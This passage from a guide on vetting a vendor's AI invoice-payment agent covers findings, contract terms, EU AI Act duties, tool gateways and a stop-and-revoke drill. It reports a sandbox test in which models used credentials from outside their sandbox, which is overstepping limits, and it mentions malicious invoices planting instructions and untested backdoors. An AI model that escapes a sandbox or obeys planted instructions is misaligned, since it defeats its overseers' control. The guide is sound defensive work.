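| A person must approve | Larger payments, new suppliers and new bank details |
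| Switched off | The fallback model, and network access for Python |
| Most it can pay in a day without a person | €150,000, including at most €20,000 to new accounts |
| Temporary limit | A clerk releases every payment until findings 1 and 2 are closed |
| Valid for | 12 months, unless a change reopens the review |

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Test of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the vendor's harness holds changes to bank details | Accounting systems manager | Before the agent releases payments | A change made with the agent's credential stays pending until the approver agrees |
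| 2. Emailed approval links work without a login | Payments manager | Before the agent releases payments | A tester who isn't logged in opens a link, and the payment stays on hold |
| 3. The vendor's staff can edit the system prompt without review | Vendor's head of engineering | 60 days | The vendor shows who reviewed its next two prompt changes, with matching hashes |
| 4. The vendor hasn't yet run the backdoor test it offered | Vendor's data scientist | 60 days | The results name the version tested and the backdoors the test would miss |
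| 5. The approver missed two of 20 dummy requests, both at month end | Finance director | The next three month ends | The deputy shares the work, and the phone log has a call for every change of bank details |

The second table leaves out the fine-tuning data because nobody can close that finding. The contractor kept no records, and a backdoor test can't recreate them. Instead, the finance director accepts the risk in writing for 12 months, after which somebody has to reconsider it.

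### When a large vendor won't answer

A small vendor will often answer awkward questions to win a sale. A very large one may send a link to its security page and decline to say more. A reviewer can then try four things, roughly in this order:

1. **Read the public documents.** These include the terms of service, the list of subcontractors, published safety tests and any entry in the STAR registry. The reviewer should save dated copies, because the vendor can edit a web page at any time.
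2. **Add limits that don't depend on the answer.** The €20,000 cap on payments to new accounts works whether or not the wholesaler knows the name of the base model.
3. **Narrow the use.** The wholesaler could buy only the version that matches invoices against orders.
4. **Choose another supplier,** after counting the cost of moving.

The second option works well for questions about what an agent can do, since the buyer's own systems can block an action, but it doesn't help with questions about what happens to data. If the vendor won't say who can read stored invoices or whether it trains on them, the buyer's only real protection is to send less data.

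A vendor's refusal to answer a question isn't evidence that something is wrong, because a company with a million customers can't fill in a questionnaire for each of them. The reviewer should still record the question as unanswered and plan for the worst plausible answer, so that vendors don't end up with fewer findings by disclosing less.

### Contract terms

Attaching the vendor's answers to the contract makes them binding, but they describe the product on a single day, so other terms have to cover what happens later. A draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, is a useful starting point. It covers contracts in which a large language model processes government data. The clause isn't in force. GSA published it in June for comment by 3 August, before taking further action, according to the agency's *General Services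 Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

Most of the second column below comes from the summary in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The incident deadline comes from Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The last column contains invented terms for the invoice agent.

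| Subject | GSA's draft | The invoice agent's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of model or subcontractor | 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing one | The same, and also for system prompts and tools |
| Weaker safeguards | Seven days' notice once the contractor identifies the change | The same, and the wholesaler may suspend the agent without penalty |
| Version pinning | Access to the successor model alongside the old one for a minimum evaluation period | The current release stays in use until the wholesaler accepts the next, for up to 90 days |
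| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours, then daily updates | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, with a list of the credentials affected |
| Audit | The government may run its own automated tests without revealing them | The wholesaler may test a copy of each release and see the full audit report |
| Training on customer data | Banned, including for models that third parties operate | Banned for the vendor, its contractor and its support desk |
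| Deletion | Secure deletion with a written certificate | The same within 30 days, including the agent's notes and attachments to support tickets |
| Exit | Export in open, machine-readable formats | The same, with 90 days' notice if the vendor withdraws the product |

The 24-hour deadline is a response to the Drift breach, in which Salesloft revoked the connections at least three days before Cloudflare learned that it was affected. A customer who is told within a day can revoke credentials and look for stolen passwords while the thief may still be able to use them.

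Advance notice is of little use unless the buyer can act on it. If the vendor announces a new model and installs it 30 days later whatever the tests show, the wholesaler has no way to refuse it. Pinning prevents this by keeping the customer on a fixed version. The pin should cover the model, prompt and tools together, since changing the prompt changes the product even if the model stays the same. It also needs an exception for urgent security fixes. GSA's draft allows emergency changes with immediate notice, as long as the contractor then describes the remedies or rollback available.

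The ban on training matters more than the deletion certificate. A vendor can delete an invoice from its storage when the contract ends, but it can't easily remove whatever a model trained on that invoice has memorised.

Private buyers shouldn't copy the whole clause. The draft calls for audit logs that don't capture government data, but the wholesaler needs account numbers in its logs to investigate fraud. Buyers should also check which version they have. The earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI systems generally, and Letson and colleagues report that it flatly prohibited components from non-US entities. The June draft allows incidental foreign components that don't create security risks or foreign control.

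PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of the revisions but called it unworkable to make contractors pass obligations down to open-weight developers. That seems right, because Moonshot has no contract with most people who download Kimi K2.5 and so can hardly owe them 30 days' notice. But a downloaded file doesn't change by itself, and the company that puts it into a product can give notice when it replaces the file. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objects to the absolute wording on "material change" and asks for time to correct a breach before the government can terminate a contract. Both points are reasonable, and listing the changes that count as material would address the first.

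A wholesaler won't get everything in the table from a large vendor, since even the US government had to soften its terms after industry feedback. The terms to hold out for are probably notice of changes with a right to stay on the old version, fast incident reports and the training ban, because the vendor controls all of these and the wholesaler can't replace them with its own settings. The right to suspend the agent without penalty may also be worth more than compensation, because vendors tend to set low caps on their liability.

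### What Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some suppliers to share information. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's edition of the amended text, sets out two relevant duties.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models.

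Article 25(2) applies when another company becomes the provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Where relevant, it must supply:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
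- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Like Article 14, both duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union's amending regulation also added breaches of these duties to the list of infringements that can lead to fines.

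Article 25 does less for a customer than it might expect, because the agreement under Article 25(4) is between the provider and its suppliers. A company that only uses a high-risk system isn't a party to that agreement and may not be able to see it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also points out that real supply chains are messier than the law's categories.

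Processing invoices isn't a high-risk use, so neither duty covers the invoice agent. That could change if the wholesaler's HR department used the agent to rank job applicants. The wholesaler would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations. If the vendor's terms rule out such uses, the vendor would owe the wholesaler no help. A line in the one-page result limiting the agent to invoices is a simple precaution.

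Article 26 of the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The vendor of a hosted product may hold the logs, so the contract should give the customer a copy.

Any buyer can still request the three items in Article 25(2). Asking about a product's known failure modes, for example, is useful whether or not the law requires an answer. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, the EU's AI Office to publish free model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers.

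### Which changes reopen the review

| Change | Example for the invoice agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces its 14-billion-parameter model | Evidence of the model's origin, and the tests with planted instructions |
| Tool | The agent gains access to a shared calendar | The combinations of the new tool with the mailbox |
| Permission | The agent may merge duplicate suppliers | That row of the access map, and the estimate of possible harm |
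| Data source | The agent reads a folder where suppliers upload files | The paths from outsiders' text to payments |
| Destination | Finance adds an address to the approved email list | Who else can receive mail there |
| Autonomy | The payment limit rises from €10,000 to €25,000 | The choice of approvals, and the cap tests |

OpenAI also lists a change of execution environment, such as moving the agent's code to a different sandbox, as a reason to review again. A breach at the vendor or a change in its ownership should prompt a review too.

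The last two examples in the table are changes that the wholesaler's own staff make, so the vendor's notices would not cover them. An administrator can raise a payment limit in ten seconds. The systems that enforce these settings should therefore alert the reviewer whenever someone changes one.

A reviewer can't fully review every release from a vendor that ships weekly, but can save the most informative tests, such as the planted invoices and the three payments of €9,900, and rerun them on each release. If the system passes them and the release notes list none of the changes above, the approval stands.

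Anthropic's own tests show how much a model's behaviour can change between versions. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox in which models could use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 in what looks like a minor update.

Even a small test would detect a change this large. In 20 independent scenarios, the replacement would use the credentials about eight times, while the current model would have an 88% chance of using them at most once. A test of that size would probably not detect a rise from 3% to 6%.

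A version pin should expire, because a new version can also be safer than the old one, and a customer who stayed on the old version would miss the improvement.

### When a connected tool gains a write action

A tool can change without a new release of the agent. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may expose a write action or a new destination after an update, and advises keeping it blocked until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

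Suppose the example contract-search server moves from version 2.1 to 2.2 and gains an action called "share contract", which emails a link to any address. The agent fetches the server's list of tools, finds the new action and can use it on the next invoice. Somebody at the wholesaler approved "contract search" months ago, but nobody there has approved "share contract".

To block this, the wholesaler or its vendor can put a gateway between the agent and its tools:

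1. At approval, the gateway stores the name, description and inputs of each permitted action, along with a hash of that definition.
2. Whenever the server supplies its list, the gateway compares every action with the stored version.
3. It hides new or altered actions from the agent and refuses any call to them.
4. It alerts the tool's owner, who reviews the action alone and in combination with the others.
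5. The action becomes available only after the owner approves it.

The refusal in step 3 matters because an agent could still call a hidden action if a malicious invoice mentioned its name.

Whoever runs the server can change what an action does without changing its definition, and the gateway won't detect this because the hash will still match. Limited credentials offer partial protection. If the server's account can only read contracts, an action that tries to edit one will fail in the contract system. "Share contract" would still work, since it only needs to read the contract before sending it. The server's network access must therefore also be limited, so that it can reach the contract system and the agent but not an email service.

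The reviewer can test all this by adding a harmless action to a test server and asking the agent to use it. The call should fail, and the owner should get an alert.

### The vendor's power over a deployed model

A vendor that hosts a model can change, restrict or withdraw it after the customer has come to depend on it. This power was at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about its terms of use, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain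 risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On this view, a military that relies on a model has to consider that a supplier who objects to a mission might interfere with it.

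Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two rulings concern different legal powers, so both can stand. Press Rundown reports that Anthropic disagreed with the September ruling and was considering further review.

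The appeals ruling concerns whether the Pentagon had grounds to see a risk. It is not a finding that Anthropic had tampered with a model. Nearly every vendor of a hosted model has the same kind of influence, which also lets the vendor fix a dangerous flaw for every customer at once.

GSA's draft clause would bar a model from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's discretionary policies, although it couldn't force anyone to retrain the model. Few private customers could obtain such a term, and it would weaken safeguards against misuse by their own staff. They could more realistically ask the vendor to list the ways it can change, restrict or suspend the service remotely, and the notice it will give for each. Customers who can't accept the vendor having that power can run an open-weight model on their own servers, but they would have to secure it themselves.

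Customers can also lose a product through a dispute they have no part in, as defence contractors using Claude did. The wholesaler should therefore know how it would manage without its agent. It receives about 95 invoices each working day, which would take one clerk roughly eight hours at five minutes each. The wholesaler therefore needs to keep at least one person who remembers how to process them by hand.

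### A stop-and-revoke drill

The wholesaler itself also needs to be able to shut down the agent. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. A stopped agent may leave behind tokens that still work, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. OpenAI recommends practising before giving an agent broad autonomy, with scenarios that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

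For the invoice agent, the drill takes about an hour on the test copy:

1. **Start some work.** The agent begins a batch of 50 test invoices, with several emails waiting in the 30-minute outbox.
2. **Stop the agent.** The finance manager does this without the vendor's help, and a colleague notes the time.
3. **Confirm that it stopped.** The colleague checks the logs of the mail, accounting and payment systems for later requests. The waiting emails must not go out when their half hour ends.
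4. **Try the old credentials.** Before revoking anything, a tester uses each one to make a harmless request. Some will probably still work, which shows why the next step is necessary.
5. **Revoke every credential** in the system that issued it. There are four, for the mailbox, the contract search, the accounting system and the payment service.
6. **Confirm the revocation.** The tester repeats the requests and also tries to obtain a new payment token, since the old one would have expired within an hour anyway. These attempts must come from an address that the systems normally accept. Otherwise they may fail because of the address, and the tester will learn nothing about the token.
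7. **Reverse the order.** With new credentials, the agent starts another batch, and the finance manager revokes its access while it is running. The tester checks whether payments already in the queue still go out.
8. **Restart.** The finance manager authorises this in writing once the logs are clean.

In the invented drill, the agent stops within two minutes and three of the four credentials stop working immediately. The contract-search credential still works 25 minutes later, because the server stores the result of its last permission check for half an hour. That is long enough for a theft like the one from Cloudflare, so the delay becomes finding 6 on the one-page result. The vendor's head of engineering must fix it before the agent releases payments, and the drill is run again to confirm the fix.
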